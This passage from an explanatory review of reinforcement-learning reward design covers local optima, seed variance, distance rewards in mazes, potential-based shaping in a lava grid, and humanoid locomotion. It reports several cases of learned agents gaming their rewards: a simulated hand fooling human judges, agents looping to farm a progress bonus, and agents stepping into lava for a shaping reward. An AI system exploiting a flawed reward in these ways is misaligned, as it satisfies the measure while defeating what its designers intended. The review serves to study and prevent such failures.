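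Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also divide tasks into stages, but learn the rewards from data. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, they infer a task's stages from videos of experts. Their agent earns reward for moving to the next stage and for progress within a stage. A separate module regulates grasping to prevent reward hacking, and another detects situations unlike those in the videos. Across 14 simulated manipulation tasks, the method learned faster and succeeded more often than several alternatives. On some difficult tasks, it matched or beat handwritten rewards.

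*DenseReward* (2026) trains a model to score a robot's progress through reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing. The score is supposed to drop when the gripper misses the object, the held object falls or the robot hits something by accident. A model that recognises a missed grasp might not have rewarded the flipped brick. But the simulated hand that hovered in front of a camera fooled human judges, and a learned model could make the same kind of mistake.

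### Running on its back

The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards in a vertical plane. In the current definition, the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the reward at each step is

forward velocity − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques at the six joints).

The reward has no term for posture, and the episode runs for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls over. Since a step lasts 0.05 seconds, each metre forward earns 20 points. Full torque at every joint subtracts 0.6 points per step.

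Irpan shows a video of a half-cheetah that learned to move forward while lying on its back. The learning algorithm was Normalized Advantage Function, a form of Q-learning for continuous actions. He offers what he calls his "best guess" about how this happened:

1. While moving at random, the robot found that falling forward earned more than standing still.
2. It repeated this until it fell forward consistently.
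3. It then discovered that one burst of force after the fall produced a backflip, which earned a little more.
4. Once it was backflipping consistently, it was easier to learn to move while on its back than to get up and run normally.

Irpan reports no test of this conjecture. Its early steps are plausible because a fall that carries the robot half a metre forward earns about 10 points, while standing still earns 0. The later steps are plausible because the episode continues after the fall. The robot spends the rest of its 1,000 timesteps on its back, so most of its new experience is of moving in that position.

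*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses another version of the task, in which the half-cheetah has to run at changing target speeds. The paper labels states in which the robot is on its back as irreversible. The robot can ask for help, and the simulator then puts it upright.

Irpan believes his robot was stuck in a local optimum. Testing that would require comparing its return with an upright runner's, but Irpan gives no return for the run in the video, and there seems to be no published measurement of the upside-down gait. For normal running, *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) reports an average return of 9,668 for a well-trained policy, which means covering at least 483 metres in 50 seconds. A robot on its back would have to average about 9.7 metres per second to match that. It probably can't, which would make Irpan right. If it could, running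 upside down would be optimal or nearly so, and a designer who objected would have to add posture to the reward.

Measured returns are available for a similar failure in Swimmer, a task in which a simulated robot moves through a fluid. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) describe a local optimum in which the robot curls up and flails without really swimming, earning a return of about 130. TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, averaged 214 on the same task, so flailing is not optimal. Henderson and colleagues warn that a flailing robot's learning curve can look like successful training, and they recommend showing videos of the learned behaviour along with its returns.

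One way to escape such behaviour is to train new agents that must differ from earlier ones. *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization* (2020) tested this on the half-cheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Most Hopper agents trained with ordinary PPO learned to jump as far as possible and then fall down. Those trained to find new policies jumped further and avoided falling. On the half-cheetah, the new agents ran much faster than the PPO agents and developed several different gaits.

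### The same reward with different random seeds

Training involves chance, for example in the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory moves. A number called the random seed determines how these turn out, so agents trained with different seeds can learn from quite different experience.

Irpan trained an agent on Pendulum, where it must balance a pendulum upright by applying torque at its pivot. The reward rises steadily as the pendulum approaches the vertical, and Irpan describes the reward landscape as "basically concave", roughly a single hill. He ran the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and seven of the runs worked. His explanation is that a policy that finds good examples early improves quickly and collects more of them, while one that finds none increasingly predicts that every change will fail.

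More recent algorithms have the same problem. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30 per cent of the runs failed. This version of the task differs from Irpan's, so the matching failure rate is a coincidence. The scores formed two clusters, one near zero. The range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, didn't include the failed runs.

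How much the seed matters depends on the algorithm and the task. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on the half-cheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups' average learning curves was statistically significant. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) tested a much simpler method, which changes the policy at random and keeps the changes that work, with 100 seeds per task. Some seeds led to locally optimal gaits, but the seed mattered less on the half-cheetah than on any other task. Tanaka and Mahmood found that results varied less between seeds with SAC than with PPO, and that normalising the activations inside PPO's networks reduced its variation.

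Training with several seeds can also help a designer diagnose a failure. If one run learns the intended behaviour and earns more than the others, the others are stuck, because all the runs had the same reward. If every run ends in the same unintended behaviour, the reward may be at fault, and the designer can check by comparing the returns of the intended and unintended behaviours.

Even successful runs can differ in ways that the reward doesn't measure. Yin and colleagues found that some of their policies for inserting a peg turned the peg round by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but required precise timing, and it often failed on the real robot. They therefore trained policies with several seeds, added random noise to each policy's actions, and kept the one that still succeeded most often.

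## Mazes with a reward for getting closer

Popov and colleagues' robot arm learned to stack bricks only when its reward included terms for distance. In a maze, rewarding an agent for getting closer to the goal can mislead it, because the point nearest the goal in a straight line may be a dead end. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (*Keeping Your Distance*, 2019) studied a reward that makes the goal the best place to end up, and found that ordinary training on it never got an agent to the goal.

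### A reward at the end of the episode

In these tasks, an episode succeeds if the agent's final state s is within a small distance δ of the goal g. The task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The shaped reward keeps the 1 and replaces the 0 with a penalty for distance:

- 1, if d(s, g) ≤ δ;
- −d(s, g), otherwise.

In the mazes, d is the straight-line distance, and the agent receives the reward once, at the end of the episode. Every failure earns less than 0, so the goal is the best end point.

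The timing of the distance reward can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose the goal is 1 metre from the start but behind a wall, and the way round is 10 metres along one corridor, 1 metre across and 10 metres back. If the agent received the distance reward after every 1-metre step, the trip would earn about −110, while standing still for 50 steps would earn −50, so standing still would be optimal. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, raised this problem. With a single reward at the end, standing still earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 1.

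Even then, the shaped reward can change the optimal policy if no policy reaches the goal every time. Suppose one policy succeeds in 60 per cent of episodes and otherwise ends 10 metres away, while another succeeds in 50 per cent and otherwise ends 1 metre away. The first earns more task reward, but its shaped reward averages −3.4, compared with 0 for the second. Trott and colleagues' mazes avoid this problem because a skilled agent can always reach the goal.

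Without discounting, a final reward of −d ranks policies the same way as a reward for each metre of progress with an equal penalty for each metre lost. This is almost potential-based shaping, but Grześ's rule would set the potential to zero when the episode stops, so an agent would get no credit for stopping close to the goal. Here the agent keeps that credit, even in a dead end. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) therefore caution in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the failures could come from the straight-line distance or from the way the agent receives the reward. Their experiments with exact potentials come later.

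### How training settles in a dead end

Trott and colleagues begin with a warped circular track. The agent moves along it for five steps, and its reward depends on where it stops. From its starting position, the agent can get closer to the goal only up to a certain point. It then has to move farther away before it can reach the goal.

Suppose the possible stopping points, in order along the track, are at distances 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 2 and 0 from the goal. The agent's policy is partly random, so its attempts end at several neighbouring points. If they end at the second, third and fourth points, they earn −3, −2 and −3. The update makes the third point more likely and the other two less likely, so the next attempts are less spread out. Fewer reach the fifth point, and the agent becomes even less likely to reach the goal by chance.

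Trott and colleagues call a local optimum *stable* if training any policy within some surrounding region leads nearly all of its attempts to end at that point. Stability therefore depends on the learner as well as the reward. A policy whose attempts were spread over the whole track would sometimes reach the goal and could learn from that.

On the track, the designers could see where the agent would get stuck. They called that point an *anti-goal* and added a bonus for ending far from it, and the agent quickly learned to reach the real goal. In a larger maze, the designers may not know where the dead ends are, and a fixed anti-goal can create a new local optimum elsewhere.

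### Two mazes and a grid of pixels

The first full test was a 10 × 10 maze with exactly one path between any two squares. The agent was a point that could move in any direction for 50 steps. It received its own coordinates and those of the goal, but no information about the walls. When Trott and colleagues trained it with PPO on the distance reward, it learned to go to a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal.

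The second maze was U-shaped, with a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, starting at one end and the goal at the other. One policy chose a new subgoal every 20 steps, and another moved the legs to reach it. PPO with the distance reward failed again, because the agent couldn't get away from the wall between it and the goal. Both agents were stuck by the test used for earlier cases, since reaching the goal would have earned them more reward.

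Trott and colleagues also tried methods that use only the sparse task reward. *Hindsight experience replay* learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the agent reached as if it had been the goal. A curiosity method, ICM, adds a bonus for situations that a separate network predicts badly. Each method had five runs per maze:

| Method | Runs that found the goal, point maze | Runs that found the goal, ant maze |
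|---|---|---|
| PPO with distance reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hindsight experience replay | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| PPO with ICM | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Sibling Rivalry is Trott and colleagues' own method. The three successful hindsight runs in the ant maze never reached a high success rate. Hindsight replay teaches an agent to reach places it has already visited, which did little in these mazes to help it reach a goal at the far end. Trott and colleagues deliberately placed all the ant's goals at the far end. They note that the task is considerably easier if some goals lie along the way, as in earlier versions of this maze.

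A distance reward can also fail without any walls. In another task, the agent moves around a 13 × 13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and can switch the pixel at its current position on or off. It has to reproduce a target picture, and its distance from the goal is the number of wrong pixels. It can finish the picture without ever making it worse. But if the target has 20 lit pixels out of 169, switching on a random pixel of the blank grid corrects an error only 12 per cent of the time and otherwise adds one. An untrained agent therefore gets more reward by leaving the pixels off. PPO with the distance reward learned to do this, much as the car learned to leave its engine off, and made no progress.

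Hindsight replay learned this task quickly, and Sibling Rivalry solved it too. DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, learned it gradually, but only when it received the distance reward at every step. DQN keeps trying random actions during training, so it continues to use the switch. The curiosity bonus failed, presumably because producing many different pictures does little to help the agent learn to produce a particular one.

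The same thing happened in a Minecraft building task, where the agent had to copy a structure block by block. With the plain distance reward, it stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to build the structures with high accuracy. Trott and colleagues didn't test other methods on this task because training took so long.

### Two attempts that avoid each other's end points

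Sibling Rivalry finds its anti-goals automatically, from the agent's own attempts. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, from the same start and with the same goal.
2. Each attempt treats the other's end point as its anti-goal, ḡ. An attempt that reaches the goal earns 1. Any other attempt earns min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)], so it does better by ending close to the goal and far from the other attempt.
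3. The algorithm always learns from the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal or if the two end points are within a distance ε of each other.
4. After collecting several pairs, the algorithm updates the policy with PPO or a similar method.

Suppose a dead end is 2 metres from the goal. If both attempts end there, each earns −2. If one ends there and the other stops 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the dead end, the first earns 0 and the second −1. Both earn more than if they had both ended in the dead end, even though the second stopped farther from the goal. No failed attempt can earn more than 0, so reaching the goal remains the best outcome.

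Leaving out the closer attempt makes the policy less likely to settle in the dead end. Under a plain distance reward, training makes the closer of two attempts more likely and the farther one less likely, so the closer attempt indicates where training is moving the policy. Once the policy reliably reaches the goal, the anti-goal and the goal are in the same place. The two distances then cancel, so a failed attempt earns 0 and the reward is the sparse task reward again.

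The same reviewer asked how the method could work in a long straight corridor, where the anti-goal pushes the attempt farther from the goal back towards the start. Suppose the goal is at 20 metres and the two attempts end at 8 and 10. The attempt that ends at 8 earns −12 + 2 = −10. It would also have earned −15 + 5 = −10 if it had ended at 5 metres, so its reward doesn't encourage it to move forward. The incentive to move forward probably comes from pairs that end close together, because the algorithm then also learns from the attempt closer to the goal, which earns −10 + 2 = −8.

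The method quickly solved a corridor test that Trott and colleagues added. It also solved U-shaped mazes of various lengths, but in the longest ones it needed a carefully chosen ε. In those mazes, nearly every point on the way round is farther from the goal than the dead end. In the 10 × 10 maze, if ε was too low, the agents spread out and made slow progress towards the goal. If ε was too high, they returned to the corridor at the top. In the pixel grid, the method worked best when it always learned from both attempts.

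The method needs a distance to the goal and complete episodes that the designer can repeat with the same goal, but it doesn't need a map of the walls. The two attempts may not need to start at the same point, since the agent learned faster when they started at different points in the same corner of the maze. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, object that the coordinates needed to calculate a distance are often unavailable, for example when an agent has only camera images. They instead train a network to estimate how many actions away the goal is, using data from an agent that moves at random. This works only if the random movement sometimes reaches the goal.

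In its summary, the NeurIPS committee called the method novel and effective but "somewhat heuristic", and said it was unclear why it worked. The paper offers a hypothesis about why, but does not prove that training will escape a local optimum.

A simpler remedy, which added a reward for the number of different regions the agent visited in an episode to the task reward, did nearly as well. Agents trained this way found the goal slightly sooner than those trained with Sibling Rivalry, but they solved the two mazes less consistently. An agent can visit many regions without learning to go to the goal.

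### Searching for new end points

Novelty search goes further and ignores the distance to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested it on a simulated wheeled robot with sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. They used an evolutionary algorithm rather than improving one policy in small steps. The algorithm keeps a population of neural networks and makes altered copies of the highest-scoring ones.

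In the ordinary version, a network's score rises as the robot's final position gets closer to the goal. In novelty search, the score depends on how far that position is from those of other robots:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where x is the final position and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest end points among the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. The distance here is squared. A robot that ends in a crowded dead end gets a low score, and the first robot to get past it gets a high one. The archive discourages the search from returning to places it has already explored.

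Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, with at most 250,000 attempts per run:

| Selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average and the distance score about 56,000. In the hard maze, where the robot has to go much farther from the goal before it can reach it, the distance score did no better than random selection.

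Novelty search doesn't need a map or a distance to the goal, but the designer must be able to recognise success to stop the search. The designer must also decide which differences between behaviours count. A rough description can be enough. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into four squares and treated all end points within a square as identical, the search still solved it consistently. But when they described each behaviour only by its distance from the goal, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance on opposite sides of the goal then counted as the same, so if one had already reached a dead end, the search could fail to treat the other's more useful position as new.

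Novelty search also depends on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering off in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and search using the distance score solved it in 2.

### Measuring the way round

A designer who has a map can fix this more directly by measuring distance along the shortest open route. Every square except the goal then has at least one move that reduces the distance, so a dead end no longer looks better than the squares around it. For example, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives up to half a point for progress along the route and up to half a point for reaching the goal by a short path. If the shortest path from the start is 20 moves, an attempt that ends just across a wall from the goal but 18 moves away earns only 0.05 points.

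*To the Max* (2024) compared rewards based on straight-line distance and path distance in simulated mazes. The straight-line reward had local optima, and success with it depended greatly on the maze's layout. The path reward worked better overall.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, tested path distance on simulated drones. Before training, they used Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to calculate the distance V from each point of a scene to the goal. At each step, the drone received a reward proportional to V before the move minus V after it, within fixed limits. The reward resembles potential-based shaping, but it has these limits and no discount factor, so the guarantee about optimal policies doesn't apply exactly.

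They trained 1,000 drones in parallel with PPO in 16 scenes, then tested the policies in eight new ones, with 50 flights per scene. The map was available only for calculating rewards during training. In the tests, the drones had to find their way with a depth camera and their other usual inputs. The success rates were:

| Target speed | Straight-line distance | Path distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% |
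| 5 m/s | 35.00% | 67.75% |
| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to local optima such as U-shaped traps. Crashes may also explain part of it, because a straight-line reward encourages a drone to fly towards a pole until it hits it, and at 9 m/s the drone has little time to turn. The table doesn't separate crashes from flights that got stuck, and it gives no range across training runs. It is therefore strong evidence that the path reward trained better drones, but weaker evidence of why.

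In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025) also trained drones using maps, which showed how long it takes to reach the goal from each point. In simulation, the drones got around large walls and out of dead ends with a success rate of 86 per cent. A real drone then flew a total of 589 metres outdoors in 20 flights without a collision.

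A path distance can be wrong if the designer doesn't know every possible route. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze that ran straight at the wall, vaulted over it, landed in the goal area and fell, which ended the episode. The paper treats the vault as undesirable because the robot hadn't learned to stay at the goal. Earlier researchers had presented a similar vault as a new capability. A path distance calculated for walking would not have encouraged the robot to try it.

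### A map that the drone makes itself

Sometimes there is no map even during training. *ScanDreamer* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated drone build a map from its depth camera as it flew, and calculated the path distance from that map, treating unexplored areas as open. When the drone discovers that a wall blocks its route, the calculated distance jumps and the drone receives a penalty, so it gains no reward overall by flying into a dead end and back out.

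They compared their system with AirDreamer, a drone-navigation agent that earns rewards for straight-line progress. AirDreamer succeeded in 59.6 per cent of test flights, averaged over three training runs with 1,560 flights each. In just over half of the flights that timed out, the drone had reduced its straight-line distance to the goal by more than a fifth but its path distance by less than a fifth. Most of these flights ended with the drone looping over ground it had already covered.

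Replacing AirDreamer's straight-line reward with the path reward reduced its success rate to 51.6 per cent. When Gao and colleagues also gave the agent the map as an input and used the map in the simulated flights the agent learns from, the rate rose to 90.3 per cent. The full system, which also discourages the drone from flying in directions its camera can't see, reached 96.3 per cent.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the path reward failed on its own because a newly discovered wall changes the reward in a way that an agent without the map can't detect. They didn't test this explanation separately. The path reward helped Zhang and colleagues' drones even though they didn't see the map either. But that map was complete before training began, so the distance from a given point to the goal never changed during a flight.

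## The lava grid and potential-based shaping in practice

The path reward that helped Zhang and colleagues' drones only resembled potential-based shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the exact form in 160 training runs on two small grids, changing only the reward. A shortest-path potential sped up learning on one grid. On the other, the agent never learned the task in three of the ten runs with the same potential and a narrow field of view.

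### One room with a wall and one with lava

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner of a room of 7 × 7 squares and has to reach the opposite corner. A straight barrier with a single gap crosses the room, and its position changes each episode. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with a task reward of 0.

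The agent can turn or step forward. It sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares and has no memory of what it saw. Episodes stop after 324 moves. Reaching the goal after n moves earns 1 − 0.9n/324, so a 20-move trip earns 0.94.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents with PPO for 3 million moves at γ = 0.99. They compared the task reward alone with the task reward plus one of these additions:

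- a straight-line potential, −d/D, where d is the distance to the goal and D is that distance at the start;
- the same potential, lowered further on squares next to lava;
- a shortest-path potential, −b/B, where b is the length of the shortest open route and B is that length at the start;
- a bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance, with no penalty for moving away.

Both distance potentials rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. They are also 0 in lava, because the guarantee requires a potential of 0 wherever an episode truly ends. The last bonus isn't potential-based and has the same flaw as the bicycle's reward.

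Every 20,000 moves, the agent attempted 20 maps that it hadn't trained on. The measure of learning speed is the area under the success-rate curve from these tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that fails every test in the first half of training and passes all of them in the second half scores 0.5. Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose the main comparisons and statistical tests before the runs, and ran ten seeds for each combination of reward, task and view.

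### The reward for dying

Suppose the agent is halfway to the goal, next to the lava, and trains with the straight-line potential. Its potential is −0.5. The lava has a potential of 0, so stepping into it earns

0.99 × 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

The start is √72, or about 8.5, squares from the goal, and the agent is about 4.2 squares from it. A step straight towards the goal would reduce the agent's distance to 3.2 and earn about 0.12. Dying therefore earns four times as much shaping reward as the best step forward.

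This advantage disappears over the whole episode. From the halfway point, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.5 on every route that ends in the goal or in lava. Stepping into lava gives the whole 0.5 at once, while the route to the goal gives it gradually. The difference in return therefore comes only from the task reward, which is more than 0.9 higher for a quick trip to the goal, so the optimal policy still avoids lava.

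An untrained PPO agent can't yet make this comparison. It evaluates a move from the rewards that soon follow and uses its critic's estimates of state values for the rest. With the study's settings, each later reward counts about 0.94 times as much as the one before. If the critic still estimates 0 everywhere, the agent values stepping into lava at 0.5 and turning on the spot beside it at about 0.08. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training.

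### What the agents learned

The results on the lava task were as follows, with deaths given as a share of episodes in the first 500,000 moves of training:

| Training reward | Area, 7 × 7 view | Area, 5 × 5 view | Early deaths, 7 × 7 | Early deaths, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.56 | 0.44 | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Straight-line, lowered beside lava | 0.47 | Not run | 56.3% | Not run |
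| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Bonus that isn't potential-based | 0.00 | Not run | 7.7% | Not run |

The shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both views. Its advantage over the task reward alone was borderline with the wider view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) and clearer with the narrower one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no reliable difference to learning speed, but it more than doubled early deaths.

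Without shaping, the agents' main obstacle was finding the gap in the lava. They died in 61 per cent of episodes in the first 50,000 moves, but after about 100,000 moves most failures were timeouts. In 88 per cent of those timeouts, the agent never crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential rises along a route through the gap, while the straight-line potential can rise towards the lava. With the wider view, 23 per cent of final test episodes under the straight-line potential timed out before the agent crossed the lava line, compared with 6 per cent under the shortest-path potential.

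Lowering the potential beside the lava to keep the agent out makes the step into the lava earn even more reward, because the potential must return to 0 there. It can also discourage the agent from using the gap, which is the only way through, because the gap lies in line with the lava.

None of the 20 agents with the other bonus learned either task. An agent one square from the goal can finish and earn about 0.96 in task reward plus 0.12 in bonus, or 1.08. If it instead turns round, steps back, turns again and returns, it earns another 0.12 every six moves. Repeating this until time runs out has a discounted value of about 1.8, so the bonus has changed the optimal policy. Over a full episode, these short laps would earn at most 6.4 in undiscounted bonuses. The agents collected about 11, so they must have found longer laps, which spend a smaller share of their moves on turning. They also died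 less often than any other group, presumably because dying would have ended the bonuses.

### Three runs that went in loops

In the room with a wall, agents with the wider view learned quickly under the task reward alone, with an area of 0.89, and neither potential changed that area much. With the narrower view, shaping lowered the area from 0.94 under the task reward alone to 0.82 with the straight-line potential and 0.65 with the shortest-path potential. Of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential, seven ended with success rates of at least 94 per cent, while the other three never learned and went in loops until time ran out.

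Khabibullaev and Dandekar had a plausible explanation. When the agent turns on the spot, its potential doesn't change, but discounting still leaves a reward of

0.99Φ − Φ = −0.01Φ.

Since the potential is negative, the shaping reward for staying in place is positive. An agent that idles at the start collects 0.01 per move, or 3.24 over 324 moves, while the shaping rewards on a 20-move trip to the goal add up to only about 1.1. With discounting, the idle agent collects 0.96 and the successful one 1, so idling doesn't become optimal. But in the failed runs, the agent collected more undiscounted reward in episodes that timed out than in those that reached the goal, about 2.5 to 2.8 against 2.1.

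To test this explanation, they added 1 to the shortest-path potential everywhere except at the goal. The potential now started at 0 and rose to 0.92 next to the goal, so turning on the spot brought a small penalty instead of a small reward. If the small reward for idling had caused the loops, this change should have eliminated them.

After the shift, two of ten runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before. The shift also gave the last step into the goal a shaping reward of −0.92, which almost cancelled the task reward of 0.94 for a 20-move trip. After 500,000 moves, five of the ten runs still succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of training episodes, compared with three before the shift.

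The cause of the loops is unknown. Reaching the goal has a higher discounted return than looping under both potentials, so the optimum had not changed and these agents were stuck. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two explanations but tested neither. The critic may be unable to learn the right values from such a small view, or normalising the rewards may give the shaping an unsuitable scale.

The experiment used two small rooms, one set of PPO settings and an agent without memory, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other tasks. The shortest-path potential uses a full map that the agent can't see. Its benefit may come partly from this extra information, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the reward's form. The comparison didn't include methods that need no map, such as Sibling Rivalry.

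### When shaping cancels out

In an actor-critic method such as PPO, a fully trained critic can remove the effect of shaping altogether. The method updates the policy according to how far the outcome of a move differs from the critic's estimate:

δ = reward + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the critic's estimate. Under potential-based shaping, the correct estimate for each state falls by Φ(s). If the critic has learned this, its new estimates are V − Φ, and the difference becomes

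reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)].

All the potentials cancel, leaving the original δ. The policy then receives exactly the same update as without shaping.

Suppose the agent is beside the lava and its policy earns an average of 0.4 in task reward from that square. Without shaping, a trained critic estimates 0.4 and stepping into lava earns 0, so δ is −0.4. With shaping, the trained critic estimates 0.9 and the step earns 0.5, so δ is still −0.4. But if the critic is untrained and estimates 0, δ is 0 without shaping and +0.5 with it, and the positive δ encourages the agent to step into lava again.

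Shaping can also cancel without a critic. REINFORCE credits each action with all the reward that follows it. Shaping changes this total by −Φ(s) whichever action the agent takes, provided the potential ends at zero. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves for γ = 1 that this leaves the average update unchanged. Since the probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, an equal push on all of them has no net effect:

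E[∇log π(a|s) × Φ(s)] = Φ(s) × ∇Σπ(a|s) = 0.

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Shaping can still make individual updates more or less noisy. A potential close to the expected return reduces the noise, because the agent learns from how much better or worse an episode went than expected.

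Shaping therefore matters most when the method looks only a short way ahead and the critic hasn't yet learned to compensate. This is why shaping can both help and harm the agent in the lava room. While the critic is still inaccurate, rewards along the shortest path can guide the agent to the gap, but the reward for entering lava can also make it step into the lava and die.

A critic with a limited view may never fully learn the potential. Two squares can give it the same observation but have different potentials, because the potential depends on the agent's position in the whole room. The critic can then learn only an average of the two, and some of the shaping reward stays in the updates. Exact cancellation also requires that the training code handle time limits correctly and not rescale rewards.

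### Adding a constant to the potential

Q-learning similarly depends on its starting values. By Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping acts like changing those values, so a potential that suits one set may not suit another. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how this affects the agent's first attempts.

If all Q-values start at the same number Q₀, the first update raises the value of a move only if

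shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀.

This applies the rule from the chain of states to each move separately. Good shaping should put moves that make progress above the threshold and other moves below it.

Even the ideal potential can fail to do this. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal values as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid, so only wrong moves earned less than 0. Q-learning found the goal quickly when the Q-values started at 0, but it hadn't converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. As in the chain, an agent whose values start too low repeats its early choices, and one whose values start too high has to try every action.

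Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, γ is 0.95 and the Q-values start at 0. If shaping adds less than 1 to a step towards the goal, the total reward is still negative, so the agent learns to avoid that step. Lowering the potential by 20 everywhere except where episodes end adds 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1 to the reward for every move that doesn't end the episode. This cancels the −1 and leaves the differences in potential between those states unchanged.

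The constant reappears in the reward when the episode ends, because the potential jumps from about −20 to 0 and the last move earns about 20 extra, wherever it happens. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when time runs out, as Grześ's rule requires. In their grid world with a step cost, agents with the right constant learned very quickly in some runs, but in others they kept returning to squares where time had once run out. This is the same problem as in the lava grid, except that here an ordinary square became attractive.

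When the reward came only at the goal and the Q-values started at 0, no such conflict arose, because the right constant was 0. For each of three starting values, only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

The constant also mattered for deep Q-networks, whose starting values are harder to control. Müller and Kudenko tested them on Mountain Car with three discrete actions and a penalty of 1 per step, using the car's speed as the potential. Only agents whose reward was shifted by 0 or 1 solved the task reliably, and a shift of 1, which cancels the step penalty, worked best. On this task, they found no sign of agents returning to places where time had run out.

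They point out another difficulty that no constant can remove entirely. If γ is 0.99 and a move raises the potential from 50 to 50.4, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1, so the agent receives a penalty for making progress. With large negative potentials, a small step backwards earns a reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that a given amount of progress always changes it by the same percentage.

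### A humanoid that is easier to tune

On a larger task, the main advantage of potential-based shaping was not faster learning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run. The basic reward was for following speed and turning commands, with penalties for things such as effort, jerky movement and falls.

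They then added three terms common in robotics, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. Under direct shaping, the robot earned each term's value at every step. Under potential-based shaping, the same terms served as potentials, so the robot earned reward only when their values changed.

In ten runs of each kind, all the robots performed broadly similarly. Those with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and earned slightly more of the basic reward. Their runs also varied less, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 under direct shaping and 2.03 without shaping.

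Without shaping, the robots ran with their legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues think this gait helped the robots stay upright early in training, but it persisted, and they often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. Since the robots with potential-based shaping earned more of the basic reward, the inward gait looks like a local optimum.

Jeon and colleagues found the clearest difference when they varied the weight of each added term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Potential-based shaping worked about equally well over most of this range. Under direct shaping, large weights made the robot pursue the added term at the expense of running. A strong reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, because a running robot naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the two methods differed in the robot's height, which direct shaping held at 0.596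 metres, close to the target, while potential-based shaping let it settle at 0.639 metres.

A badly guessed weight therefore does less harm with potential-based shaping. This is useful in robotics, where designers spend much of their effort tuning many reward weights.

However, Jeon and colleagues didn't use the exact rule. They found that training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the rest of the algorithm. As *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes, the guarantee requires the same discount factor in both places. The size of the departure is easy to calculate:

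Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

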